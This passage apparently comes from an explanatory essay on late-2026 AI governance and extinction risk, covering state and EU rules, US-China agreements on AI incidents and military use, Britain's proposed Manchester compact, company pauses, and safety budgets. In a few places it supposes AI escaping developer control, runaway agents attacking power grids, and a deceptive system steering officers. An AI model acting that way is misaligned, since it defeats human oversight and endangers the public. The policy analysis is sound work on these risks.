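The United States has some binding protections at state level, although JB Branch of Public Citizen, an American campaign group, complained in September that the country's only protections were voluntary. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a strict bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed a milder one a year later. The new law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control, and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a company can comply without considering extinction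 separately.

The European Union's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose AI models lists loss of control as one of four serious risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the code agree to assess and reduce all four, and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Both the code and the Act make companies look for the risk of losing control of AI, but neither bans superintelligence.

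Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law.

Trump rejects calls to slow down and treats winning the AI race against China as a priority. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all wanted more government oversight than he did.

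### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump has been more willing to discuss the dangers with China. In September he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments described the agreement in nearly identical words.

A channel of this kind could matter if runaway AI agents broke into another country's power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would otherwise assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. The channel could therefore help prevent an accidental war. It would do much less to stop an AI from escaping, and its usefulness would depend on details such as what counts as an incident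 and who answers the call.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major" military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The difference is large in practice, because armies make thousands of minor decisions for every major one.

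Such a rule would reduce the risk that an automated system starts a nuclear war. RAND's team thought that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the rule addresses a danger mostly separate from extinction. It would also help less against a deceptive AI, because an officer who sees only what the system shows him may approve whatever it recommends.

Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough from the meeting, which came days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an AI arms control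 treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Britain's year at the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, went further than either president. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and it saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

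Burnham proposed that humans stay in control of AI systems, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts check how companies manage those risks, and that the public share in the benefits. He also set up and will chair a cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

This comes close to treating loss of control as a political priority, although the institute's phrase "significant consequences for harm" could mean something far short of extinction. Burnham also had a more immediate worry, because days earlier a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had forced Britain's welfare ministry to take services offline. He admitted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act. If Coxon is right about the end of the decade, about a third of the remaining time will have passed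 by the summit, before anyone has signed an agreement.

### Limits that companies set themselves

Sanders's office listed earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if it moved faster than their safeguards. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, according to Semafor, but that autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some work.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks companies can make AI safe but need to slow down to do so. He asks for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress.

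The speed limit targets the first step in the usual argument for extinction, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. If a company would otherwise start using a better model for research every 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by at most 12%, compared with 50% to 75% for the wait Amodei recommends. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

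Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to work on security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats the charge that this is marketing. It objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and that the company released new products on schedule. The newsletter still accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to let in could make later promises easier to check.

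OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a changing limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, used together with other tests. Two models with the same perplexity can differ in how well they hack computers or hide their aims, so much of the assessment would have to rely on the other tests. OpenAI gave no figure for the first limit and named no body to enforce it.

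It did say that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had set it back against competitors. Both companies have therefore given up some speed, but they still aim to build much more capable AI.

### Which dangers do these measures address?

Few of these measures are specifically about extinction. Many would make it less likely by keeping people in control of AI, but someone worried only about hacking would also have reason to support them.

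| Measure | Dangers it addresses most directly | Status at the end of November 2026 | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Extinction | Signed, with no commitments | None |
| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | Loss of control, lost jobs and freedoms, extinction | Signed, with no commitments | Until its two conditions hold |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems beyond human control | In committee | Permanent |
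| California law and EU code | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | In force | None |
| US–China incident channel | Hacking and runaway agents | Agreed, with details unsettled | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Automated warfare | Announced | None |
| Manchester compact | Loss of control | Proposed | To be signed by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | Rapid self-improvement | Company policy | 14 days per model |

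The proposed ban would be permanent and California's law has no end date, but later legislators could repeal either within the contributor's thousand years. The possibility of repeal matters little if the danger comes early, but if the danger comes in the 26th century, measures taken now can help mainly by establishing institutions and habits that last.

In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for loss of control, and also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The last two proposals address jobs, and a government could adopt both without changing the chance of extinction.

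### How much money and time?

The United States gives its AI testing centre about $10 million a year, which is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, the Associated Press reports. Together the two bodies therefore receive around $90 million. El Louadi's projection for worldwide spending on AI research and development in 2025 was $250 billion, or about $2,800 for every dollar that the two governments give these bodies:

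$250 billion ÷ $90 million ≈ 2,800

The comparison leaves out universities, other governments and the safety teams inside AI companies, which may well spend more than both institutes. But even if all spending on safety were 20 times the institutes' budgets, it would be less than 1% of the $250 billion. The institutes also work on cyberattacks and other dangers, so only part of their money goes towards preventing extinction.

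A small budget shows neglect only if more money would do some good. Shulman and Thornley allowed $10 billion for AI safety and governance over ten years, about 100 times what the American centre would receive in that time. By their method, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify that spending, so a government that accepts the method but refuses to spend more must think the money would achieve almost nothing.

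Ordinary Americans probably don't realise how little governments spend on preventing human extinction. The median guess in Coleman and colleagues' survey was 2% of global income for all causes of extinction, which would be more than $2 trillion a year.

Legislators have also given the issue little time. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, an American think tank, observed that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no hearings on AI scheduled for the next four months. A hearing would have required little more than an afternoon, and senators could have thought it worthwhile without accepting Hubinger's 10% estimate.
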